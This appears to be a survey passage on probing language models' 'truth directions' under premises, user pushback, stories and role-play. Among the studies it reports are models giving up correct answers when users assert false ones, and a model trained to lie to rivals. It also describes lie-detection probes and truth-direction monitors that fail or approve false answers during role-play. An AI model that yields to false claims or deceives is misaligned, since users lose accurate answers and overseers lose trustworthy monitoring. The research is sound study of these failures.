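Schouten and colleagues used two datasets. EntailmentBank contains school science questions and facts that support the right answers. SNLI contains descriptions of pictures that the model cannot see. In a typical SNLI example, the premise is "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis is "The children are wet". The researchers deny a premise by adding text that says it is incorrect.

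They trained some probes on hypotheses alone, as in an ordinary truth-direction experiment, and others on hypotheses that followed an affirmed premise. Training on these labels partly teaches the second group to accept the premise, because a claim about an unseen picture can be labeled true only on the basis of the premise's description. The table shows results for the difference-of-means probe on Llama-2-7B, at the layer where it was most accurate. The middle columns give the average score of hypotheses that the premise supports.

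| Data | Probe trained on | Premise affirmed | Premise denied | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Hypotheses alone | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Science | Hypotheses after premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Pictures | Hypotheses alone | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| Pictures | Hypotheses after premises | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

(The average score without a premise was about 0.5 in every row, but this average also includes hypotheses that the premise contradicts.)

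On the science questions, the direction mostly followed what the text asserted. When the text called a supporting fact incorrect, that fact's effect on the score usually disappeared or reversed, even for the probe trained without premises. Denial made much less difference on the picture descriptions. "The children are wet" tended to score high after the text mentioned children playing in water, even if the text called that description wrong.

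A model that weighed the text against its own knowledge should do the opposite. It has good reason to doubt a text that denies a school science fact, but the text is its only evidence about a picture it can't see. The low E4 on the pictures is therefore very unlikely to come from the model's own view of the premise. One explanation is the wording, since Schouten and colleagues point out that a description can be incorrect in a detail, such as the number of children, so the children may well be wet. The probe may also respond to related words regardless of whether the text affirms or denies them.

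The effect of a premise also depends on the model's training and the layer. Schouten and colleagues compared the base version of OLMo-7B with a version trained to follow instructions. Whether the text affirmed or denied the premise made more difference in the later layers of the instruction-trained version. They suggest that this kind of training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. In Llama-2-7B, they found no layer where a probe both did better than guessing and was unaffected by the premises, so the model doesn't seem to keep its prior beliefs entirely separate from what it has just read. Llama-2-13B was not consistently more coherent.

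Most of the probes were more accurate than the model's own choice between "correct" and "incorrect". After affirmed premises, the model was right about 80% of the science hypotheses and 62% of the picture hypotheses, while the probes in the table that were trained on hypotheses alone reached 89% and 88%. The model therefore did not fully use the information in its activations about what follows from a premise when it answered.

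### Premises that should make no difference

Two further error scores measure the effect of premises that have no bearing on the hypothesis. For E1, Schouten and colleagues replaced every letter of the premise with a random one, and for E2 they used an unrelated premise. Both scores are relative to the effect of the real premise, so a value of 1 means that the irrelevant premise had just as large an effect.

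For probes trained on hypotheses alone, the values were often close to 1, meaning that a line of gibberish could move a hypothesis along the direction about as far as a relevant fact could. The difference-of-means probe had an E1 of 0.68 and an E2 of 0.79 on the science questions, and 0.91 and 1.06 on the pictures. Training with premises lowered all four values to between 0.46 and 0.61.

A change in one statement's score after added text is therefore weak evidence that the model has accepted the text. An experimenter needs to compare it with the change after irrelevant text of the same length and format. The high values for gibberish don't show that it persuades the model of anything, because those values measure movement in either direction, so random shifts up and down would also produce them. Relevant premises, however, moved the averages the expected way.

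Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models were only partly coherent and that attributing beliefs to them based on current probes would be misleading. The incoherence could come from the probes or from the models. The team used several probing methods to reduce the risk that a flaw in one method explained the results.

The direction also changes when a statement has context. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) fitted truth directions with and without context in four models and measured the angle between them. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and converged in the middle ones. Context that conflicted with a model's stored knowledge changed the geometry more than context that agreed with it. A probe trained on isolated statements may therefore be least reliable where a text contradicts what the model knows, and those are the cases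 needed to tell whether the direction follows the text or the model's own belief.

### Moving a premise along the direction

The probe's scores alone can't show whether the model uses a premise's position on the truth direction when it processes the next statement. To test this, Schouten and colleagues took science premises that the text had affirmed and pushed their representations towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, without changing the words. They then measured the next statement, the hypothesis, along the same direction.

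Hypotheses that followed from the premise scored as less true on this measure, and those that contradicted it scored as more true. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points. The direction found by logistic regression had a smaller effect than the others, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiments on Spanish vocabulary.

This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than a correlation would be. The model seems to use how true it has marked one statement when it marks the next. If a text can make the model mark a false premise as true, the error can spread to whatever follows from that premise.

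### The author of a text as a source

These experiments rule out a simple version of the speaker-belief reading. According to a linguistics textbook from eCampusOntario, people who assert a proposition publicly present themselves as believing it. If a truth direction tracked only what the writer asserted, "The city of Baghdad is in China" would be classified as true, along with every other plain statement, and no probe could separate true statements from false ones. A defender of the speaker-belief reading has to say that the model infers the author's beliefs from other evidence, including earlier sentences.

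The science results fit that version, since an author who calls a fact incorrect presumably doesn't believe it, but they fit other explanations equally well. The model might treat the text as evidence about the world and revise its own credence. It might also treat the premise as a supposition, as a student does when a logic exercise begins "Suppose that all cats can fly". Schouten and colleagues mention this possibility. Their results cannot separate these explanations, because the texts have no identifiable author and the experiments never vary the author's reliability.

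### A partner's claim in a conversation

A conversation has a definite speaker other than the model. Linguists distinguish what each speaker is committed to from the common ground, which is what everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation. In one textbook's example, Bo says there is tomato sauce and ground beef in the fridge, and Aya decides on spaghetti. Bo's claim has entered the common ground, whether or not anyone has looked in the fridge. A truth direction could follow the common ground, which may differ from the facts and from any speaker's private opinion.

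In *Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions* (2026), Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger studied two language models working together on a task through dialogue. Tran reports their result in *Not One Belief* (2026): an assertion by one model can shift the other's linear representation of whether a proposition is true. This extends the finding on written premises to assertions by a conversation partner. The reason for the shift remains unclear, because accepting a partner's word is often sensible when collaborating.

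Tran's own study, from October 2026, asks what happens to a probe when a user responds to a model's answer. The model first answers a short factual question. A linear probe learns to predict from the activations over that answer whether it is correct. Tran then freezes the probe and applies it to the model's next answer, after one of several replies from the user:

- asking again, with an instruction not to change the answer unless the model is sure it was wrong;
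- agreeing with the answer and asking for it again;
- disputing the answer and stating a false one;
- disputing the answer and stating the correct one.

This probe differs from a standard truth direction because it learned from the model's own answers instead of labeled statements. It also uses the last layer, where Mallen and colleagues found that probes can start to follow the model's output. Tran declines to call it a truth direction and does not claim that it causes the answers.

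On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on average for wrong answers that the model repeated after the user asked again. If the probe followed the truth, the score should not have changed, because the answers were equally wrong both times. The rise was just as large when the wording of the answer stayed the same. The score also rose, by 0.64, when the user supplied the correct answer and the model switched to it. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps or adopts, whether or not it is true. However, the score fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a correct answer, which fits this description poorly.

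These figures exaggerate the effect because they come from questions in the probe's training data. A probe that fits this data almost perfectly scores the wrong answers in it near 0 and the correct ones near 1, so almost any later change in the activations will raise the wrong answers' scores and lower the correct ones'. Tran therefore repeated the analysis with probes that were not trained on the test questions. The table shows the average change in score for wrong answers that stayed wrong.

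| Model | User asks again | User agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.32 | +0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | Negative | Negative |
| Phi-4 | Negative | Negative |

The effect remains clear on Qwen2.5-7B. The results on Llama-3-8B give some support, after Tran cut off text the model had generated past the end of its answer. The pattern does not hold on the other four models. The small rises for Qwen2-7B are compatible with no change, and the results for Qwen2.5-14B move in opposite directions for the two replies. This evidence therefore falls well short of showing that truth probes in general follow whatever a model has committed to.

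Even on Qwen2.5-7B, the user's opinion doesn't explain the rise, because the score went up by the same amount whether the user called the wrong answer correct or merely asked for it again. The rise more likely comes from the model's own first answer, which it reads before answering again. That answer might work like one of Schouten and colleagues' affirmed premises, although nobody has tested this.

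### Learning from a speaker or adopting the speaker's view

A truth direction that shifts towards what someone has said could still represent the model's belief, because a reasonable listener learns from testimony. How far the listener should move depends on the speaker's reliability and on what the listener already knows. If a speaker is right 90% of the time about yes-or-no matters, their assertion multiplies the listener's odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A listener whose credence was 0.5 should move to 0.9, but one whose credence was 0.01 should move only to about 0.08. If the speaker is right just 10% of the time, the listener who started at 0.5 should move down to 0.1.

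A direction that represents the speaker's belief should instead place all of these assertions on the true side, as it would the Ptolemaic astronomer's. A sincere speaker who is usually wrong believes his claims as firmly as an expert does.

No experiment in this section varied both the speaker's reliability and the strength of the model's prior knowledge, but some of the results are hard to explain as sensible updating. An anonymous text's denial of a school science fact should have had little effect, and a string of random letters should have had none.

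Tran's records of the models' answers support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B initially got 119 of 200 trivia questions right. When the user stated the correct answer, without saying that the model was wrong, it corrected 57 of its 81 errors, or 70%. When the user stated a false answer the same way, it gave up 77 of its 119 correct answers, or 65%. If the model had given weight to its own knowledge, it should have accepted the false answers much less often than the correct ones. When the user only objected "I think that's wrong", it gave up 71 correct answers and corrected only 12 errors.

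Irrelevant text also lowered accuracy. For four models, Tran inserted a sentence from a document about the question that did not contain the answer. Accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly twice fell from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

But a model can repeat a user's answer without rating it as true. Tran also had Qwen2.5-7B label its own answers "true" or "false", and recorded the probability it gave to "true". In the version where the user disputed the answer and offered a false one, 30 answers changed from right to wrong, and the probability of "true" fell by 0.85 on average. It can't have started above 1, so it must have averaged below 0.16 for the new answers, which means the model generally rated them as probably false.

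After the user's false claim, asking the model whether its answer was true was a better guide to correctness than the frozen probe on its activations. Asking the model separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.85 before the claim. The probe's AUROC on unseen questions fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

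## Are a story character's beliefs stored apart from the facts of the story?

A character in a story can hold a false belief that no sentence in the text asserts. Psychologists use such stories in false-belief tasks, which test whether young children understand that other people can be wrong. In a classic version, Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. To answer correctly, a child has to say that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, even though she knows the chocolate is in the green one. A language model processing the story also needs to distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is. Researchers have used probes to test whether the model's activations represent both.

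### Probes for the observer and for the character

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) ran this test on two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat, with short stories from the BigToM collection. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about the pitcher and gave the statement two labels, an "oracle" label for what an all-knowing observer would say and a "protagonist" label for what Noor would say.

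| Version | Statement about the pitcher | Observer's label | Noor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | It contains almond milk | True | True |
| Noor sees the swap | It contains oat milk | False | False |
| Noor does not see the swap | It contains almond milk | True | False |
| Noor does not see the swap | It contains oat milk | False | True |

They then trained a linear probe on each attention head's output at the last token. In Mistral, the probes on many heads predicted the observer's label accurately, and the best reached 97.8%. On the protagonist's label, most probes did no better than guessing. The ten best probes for that label were all in layer 10, and the top one reached 78.3%.

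A linear probe could score almost as high as that 78.3% even if the head didn't represent Noor's belief. Suppose the head carries only two separate pieces of information: whether the statement fits the end of the story, and whether Noor saw the swap. Noor believes the statement if both answers are yes or both are no. A linear probe adds up evidence, so it can't apply this rule, but it can get three of the four combinations right, which is 75%. Zhu and colleagues compared their ten best heads with a 75% baseline, and all ten beat it by one to three points. These heads may therefore combine the two pieces of information into something like Noor's belief, but the margin is small.

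The researchers also trained a joint probe to sort statements into all four rows at once. The best head reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe could succeed on a head that doesn't represent Noor's belief, because the two separate pieces of information are enough to tell the four rows apart.

### Steering the answers

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the models use these directions by adding them to the activations while the models answered questions such as "Does Ravi believe the branch has ripe mangoes or no ripe mangoes?" The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the character's belief was true and when it was false, and the percentage of stories for which the models answered both versions correctly.

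| Direction added | Mistral: true | Mistral: false | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true | DeepSeek: false | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "the protagonist believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "the observer accepts it" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Towards "the protagonist believes it but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

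Without steering, Mistral usually answered with the facts of the story even when the character couldn't have known them. Steering along the protagonist's direction barely changed its answers, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this was because the observer's signal was stronger. Steering along the joint probe's direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs. On ToMi, a set of stories with different templates, it raised accuracy on false beliefs from 63.8% to 71.0%.

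DeepSeek's results are harder to interpret as better tracking of beliefs. The model gained 27 points on false beliefs but lost 10 on true ones, and the share of stories where it got both versions right barely changed. The steering may have just pushed DeepSeek towards answering as if the character had missed the event.

### Whose view is the observer's?

The observer's label marks only what is true within the story, but Zhu and colleagues treat it as the model's own belief. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, follows them and takes the two probes as evidence that the models distinguish themselves from others. Noor's pitcher doesn't exist, so there is no fact about the world for the probe to track. It also isn't clear that the model has a credence about the pitcher. Someone who reads Sherlock Holmes can report that Holmes lives in Baker Street without believing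 that such a detective lived there.

The observer's label also matches what the narrator presents as true. Both probes could therefore be following a speaker or character, as the speaker-belief reading holds, with the observer's probe following the narrator. BigToM can't separate the narrator's view from the model's, because its stories are about everyday events on which the model has no prior view. To do that, researchers would need stories that contradict what the model knows, such as one set in a world where the Sun goes round the Earth.

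### Model size, tuning and prompts

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, using the main activations instead of single attention heads. Accuracy on the observer's label quickly approached 100%, often in the first layers. Even the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, reached 95%. A model that small is unlikely to follow a plot well, so the probe may be detecting something simpler. In Noor's story, for example, the true statement is the one that matches the last change described.

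The protagonist's label was much harder for probes to recover, and they managed it only from the middle layers on. Accuracy was about 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Training a model to follow instructions raised accuracy most in the smaller models, by up to 29 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and made little difference in the largest. Probes given randomly shuffled labels did no better than guessing, so the original probes weren't just memorizing the training examples.

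Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the prompt without changing the story's meaning. Accuracy on the protagonist's label fell when they put ten random tokens before the statement or added a statement from an unrelated story. It also fell when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, although this should have helped. It rose only when they spelled out what the protagonist had believed at the start. Accuracy on the observer's label stayed at about 95% or higher throughout.

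Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models with the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers. This raised the share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right from 47% to 91%, without the trade-off between versions seen in DeepSeek. They interpret this vector as the direction for taking another person's perspective. But it also improved answers about control stories in which the event changed nothing, so part of its effect may be to favor correct answers in general.

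### How a model looks up what a character saw

Probes can show that information about a character's belief is present, but not how the model arrives at an answer. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps to an answer in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, so the model should answer "unknown" when asked what a character believes is in a container that the character did not see being filled.

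According to their account, a question about what Carla believes is in the cup leads to these steps:

1. While reading the story, the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee all get the mark "second".
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee".
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, it brings their marks to the final token and uses attention to find the drink stored with matching ones. This search returns only the mark "second".
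4. Another search uses that mark to fetch the word "coffee".

The researchers call each search a *lookback*. To test the account, they wrote a second story in which Carla came first and filled the cup with tea. They copied the activations at the final token from this story into the original one. The model should output "tea" if those activations held the answer itself, or "beer", which is wrong for both stories, if they held only the mark "first". It output "beer" when they copied activations from layers 34 to 52 and "tea" when they copied them from layers after 56. The model therefore seems to locate the answer before retrieving it.

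If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model marks that sentence too and later uses the mark to retrieve information about Carla. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations over this sentence from a story where the character could see the other's actions into one where he could not. Doing this in layers 10 to 23 was enough to change the answer from "unknown" to the drink. After layer 31, copying the activations over the question and answer instead had the same effect. In the layers between those ranges, they had to copy both, as they would expect if the model is matching one mark against the other there.

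On this account, the model stores what happened and who could see it as it reads, and works out Bob's belief only when a question requires it. The evidence comes from 80 stories whose questions the model answered correctly. Their characters are mostly ignorant rather than mistaken, though the researchers report that the mechanism also appears in BigToM.

### One place for belief and reality

When a character holds a false belief, the text gives two conflicting values for the same object. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They asked open models from three families to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They then looked for small sets of directions in the activations that they could copy between prompts to change the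 answer.

One set of directions, which Steele and colleagues call the *value slot*, held the color. Directions found by changing answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, with about 87% to 95% of the full effect. The slot therefore doesn't distinguish the color Anna believes the cup is from its real color. That distinction depends on other directions, over the last token of the question, which they call the *router*. When they copied the router for belief from a prompt about a different object in a different color, the model always switched from the cup's real color to the one Anna believed in, never to the color from the other prompt. A separate router did the same for reality. Removing the router for belief from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

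An ordinary probe would not have revealed this division of labor. In one of the Qwen models, a linear probe on the color word identified with 100% accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. The activations over that word therefore encode which sentence it came from, but the part of them that controls the answer does not use this information. The experiments used models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and a few rigid templates, so the mechanism may differ in ordinary prose.

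Models seem to use the same format for other contexts. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion paper, Steele and colleagues contrast an object's real color with its color in a painting, a film, the past or someone's belief. Directions that control one kind of context also control the others, with 71% to 89% of the full effect across three model families. Truth within a story could be one context among several, with reality as the default. When a prompt ended only with "The cup is", the models gave the real color in at least 75% of cases.

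A model's answers about what one character knows can still depend on what another character knows. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) asked Olmo2 13B about a character who always knows where an item is. The model's answers depended partly on whether a different character also knew.

### Confirming that someone holds a false belief

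Models have the most trouble when the mistaken person is the user. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave models a statement of the form "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. On average, the models confirmed the belief 92.1% of the time when X was true but only 54.4% when it was false. For GPT-4o, the figures were 98.2% and 64.4%. When the believer was a third person such as Mary, the models confirmed false beliefs about 81% of the time.

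The later journal version covered 24 models. Those released since GPT-4o correctly confirmed that a third person held a false belief 95% of the time, but did so only 62.6% of the time when the belief was the user's (Dolan, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, 2025). These models can therefore separate a belief from the facts, and they usually do so for a third person. Suzgun and colleagues found that the models often corrected the user instead of answering the question (Nature Asia, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, 2025). Post-training may explain this, since it rewards an assistant for correcting a user's errors.

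More recent models still have the problem, though its size depends heavily on the wording. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) repeats the first-person test on ten models, replacing "believe" with other expressions such as "am certain", "was told" and "seriously doubt". Depending on the expression, the models' average accuracy ranged from 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones to 14 points lower. Negative expressions such as "don't believe" removed or reversed the gap. This would make sense if the models tend to confirm attitudes they agree with, because a user who doubts a false claim is right.

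Current models follow who knows what in a conversation much better than models did in 2023. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a LessWrong post, reruns part of FANToM, a test in which people leave a conversation and miss what the others say. A model passes only if it correctly answers every question about a given piece of information. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and people scored 87.5. Some of the remaining errors are debatable. For example, when a speaker greeted Nina as Elena, the model reasonably concluded that he thought she knew what Elena knew.

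### What a probe trained on plain statements would read

Zhu and Bortoletto trained their probes on labeled stories. Their results show that a probe can be trained to recover a character's belief with limited accuracy. They don't show whether a truth direction found with statements about cities would track the character's belief or the observer's. Suppose we apply that direction to "The pitcher contains almond milk" after the version in which Noor misses the swap. It should classify the statement as true if it tracks the observer's belief and as false if it tracks Noor's.

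A probe trained on plain statements might track neither the facts of the story nor the character's belief. On Schouten and colleagues' unseen pictures, denying a description made little difference to probes trained on statements alone. Such a probe could also respond to the mention of almond milk regardless of what happened to the pitcher. Training on labeled stories teaches a probe to use the outcome, which training on statements about cities doesn't require.

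Testing the probe on "Noor thinks the pitcher contains oat milk" would not help, because the sentence is true even though the claim inside it is false, as with the reports of what Alice says. Having the model speak as Noor and say only "The pitcher contains oat milk" removes this ambiguity.

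## Does the direction follow the character a model is playing?

If a truth direction follows the character a model is playing, that character's false claims should score as true on it. Two studies from 2026 tested this, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a truth direction reversed as the model took on a role during a conversation. In the other, a probe trained on carefully chosen data still separated true answers from false ones when models played characters who deny basic facts.

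### Measuring truth during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. "Yes" and "No" were therefore correct equally often. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective experiences, such as what pain feels like.)

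The researchers added each question to the end of a conversation twice, once with each answer, and saved the activations over the word "Yes" or "No". They could then measure how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not give. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was correct, and kept the rest for testing.

They summarized the results with a margin score. Let φ(q, a) be the regression's score for answer a to question q, before the sigmoid, and let a⁺ be the correct answer and a⁻ the incorrect one. Then

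margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)],

where the sum covers all the questions in a set. Suppose that, for the question about sound, the correct answer "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3 instead. A negative margin means that, overall, the direction ranks wrong answers above correct ones. A conversation that lowers both scores by the same amount has no effect on the margin.

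### Opposite day

The first direction came from questions asked without any earlier conversation. The researchers then tested it after a short exchange in which the user declared it opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The model played along with two wrong answers, including that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After this exchange, the margin on new generic questions had become negative. A direction for right and wrong, fitted on questions about ethics, also reversed. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern, though less cleanly.

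Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction reversed because it tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. Post-training teaches models to answer truthfully, so the expected answer is normally the true one, but on opposite day it is false. A speaker's belief is a poor explanation for the reversal, since nobody playing this game believes that the Earth is larger than the Sun.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studies this ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies might learn to detect either the secret bit or the answer the game requires, because the two always match. With rivals they are always opposite, so any probe's scores there satisfy

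AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the secret bit.

Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. In the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit in conversations with rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the bit. However, this second probe had about twice as much training data, and it may have detected a stored copy of the bit from the prompt, which would be weaker evidence of a belief.

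Small details of a probe's training can change which of the two it learns. In a Llama model, two probes both scored perfectly on conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity similarly. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, so that the regression had to find a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers in both settings. They also chose the layer where this direction worked best on generic questions in every context, including the conversations they wanted to study.

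They then replayed two conversations as if Gemma had written them, though it had not. One was a published conversation with a model about its own consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centers of the body in some Indian religious traditions) and eventually calls itself a god.

The margin stayed positive for generic questions in both conversations but became negative for questions about the topic under discussion. The table shows the percentage of questions Gemma itself answered correctly in each context.

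| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The model's answers and the direction changed together. After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong but still answered 95% of the general questions correctly. A monitor that used the direction to check Gemma's answers would have tended to approve the false ones. The researchers included chakras as a less ambiguous case because the correct answers about a model's consciousness are open to debate.

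The reversal appeared in every layer where the direction worked reliably, starting about a third of the way through the model. It also appeared when the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so it didn't depend on another model's words. Contrast-consistent search was even less stable. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that worked well without a conversation. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance even on generic facts.

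### A change of role or a change of belief?

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the conversation had persuaded the model, as a defender of the model-belief reading could say. They used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's readings on questions about consciousness swung back and forth with the side it was playing. It would be odd for a belief to reverse with every message, and the researchers conclude that the model was playing a role and had not changed its underlying knowledge or beliefs.

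A single exchange could also reverse most of the change in the margin for questions about chakras, but the margin did not become positive. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message that told the model it was being evaluated and asked it to review its replies, followed by a scripted response that criticized the earlier claims. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

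Openly fictional text had much less effect. When a user asked for a story and the model wrote one about a civilization inside the Sun, the readings barely changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed them more, but still far less than the conversations had. This fits a version of the speaker-belief interpretation in which the speaker is whoever gives the next answer, which would be the assistant after a story but the character who claimed to be a god after the chakras conversation.

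The direction could still track what the speaker is likely to say instead of what the speaker believes. Someone assigned one side of a debate defends it whether or not they believe it. After a long conversation in favor of chakras, a denial would also be surprising, and training on opposite day separates truth from the expected answer in only one kind of context. The results therefore count against the direction following the facts in every context, but they don't establish that it follows a character's belief.

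The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Larger models may adapt more to a role, or the smallest one may be worse at following a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, because each needs its own questions. They also point out that asking a question might change the model's role, and that activations saved after an answer can't show what caused that answer.

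To test for a causal effect, they fitted another direction at the token before the answer. Without a conversation, steering along it made the model more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "Yes" less likely, while after the consciousness conversation it had roughly its usual effect. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a character trait such as assertiveness also depends on which persona the model is playing, so a probe fitted on the default assistant may work less well on other personas.

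### Fifteen characters who deny facts

Von Klinski and colleagues collected answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. They wrote prompts for 15 characters. Five could exist today, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fiction, such as a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The other five come from the past, such as a phrenologist and the Ptolemaic astronomer. The prompts described each character but were not allowed to state how the model should answer or what the character believed about the facts in question.

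Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once in character, which produced 8,916 responses. The answers were short sentences that clearly implied yes or no. For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, the assistant cited the evidence that it was real, and the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it in Hollywood.

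The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and falsely in character. They also sampled the assistant's answer five times to check that it was consistent. These checks ensure that the models could state the facts their characters denied. But they also remove every question the assistant gets wrong, so a probe that followed the facts would score the same as one that followed the assistant's default belief. That default belief may not be the right standard for the model's own view during role-play. Cooney and colleagues warn that a role-play prompt might lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its answer would not be a lie.

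### True and false answers under the same prompt

In these responses, every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a character's prompt, so a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting the kind of prompt. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the character's prompt. The Ptolemaic astronomer then gives the true answer in one copy and the false one in the other. The table shows the AUROC that idealized probes would have in each test.

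| What the probe follows | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The default assistant's belief | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the prompt describes a character | 1 | 0.5 |
| The speaker's belief | 0.5 | 0 |
| Whether the answer suits the prompt | 0.5 | 0 |

The assistant believes its true answer and the astronomer believes his false one, so a probe for the speaker's belief should rate both answers as true when each has its own prompt. When the astronomer gives both answers, the probe should always rank the false one higher.

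The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, and a new probe of their own. The table shows the results on Llama, averaged over the 15 characters.

| Probe | Training data | Own prompt | Character's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | Facts about cities and Spanish words | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Chat statements | The same facts, stated by the assistant | 0.899 | 0.885 |
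| Apollo | True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Honesty PCA | Similar pairs, without supervised training | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Motives | Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Did-You-Lie | Replies to a question about whether the last answer was a lie | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat | Answers that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
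| Helpful AI | "Yes" and "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| Self-description | "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| New probe | Facts, including answers that disobey an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Most of the earlier probes did well when each answer had its own prompt. When both answers followed the character's prompt, the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes did worse than guessing. The model would not normally give the true answer in character, but that does not fully explain the result. In a control, both answers followed the assistant's prompt, where the false answer was just as out of place as the true answer had been in character. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.991 and the Apollo probe 0.819.

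The Did-You-Lie probe may fail because the model stays in character when it answers the probe's follow-up question. For example, an astronomer who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth can say so and then sincerely deny having lied.

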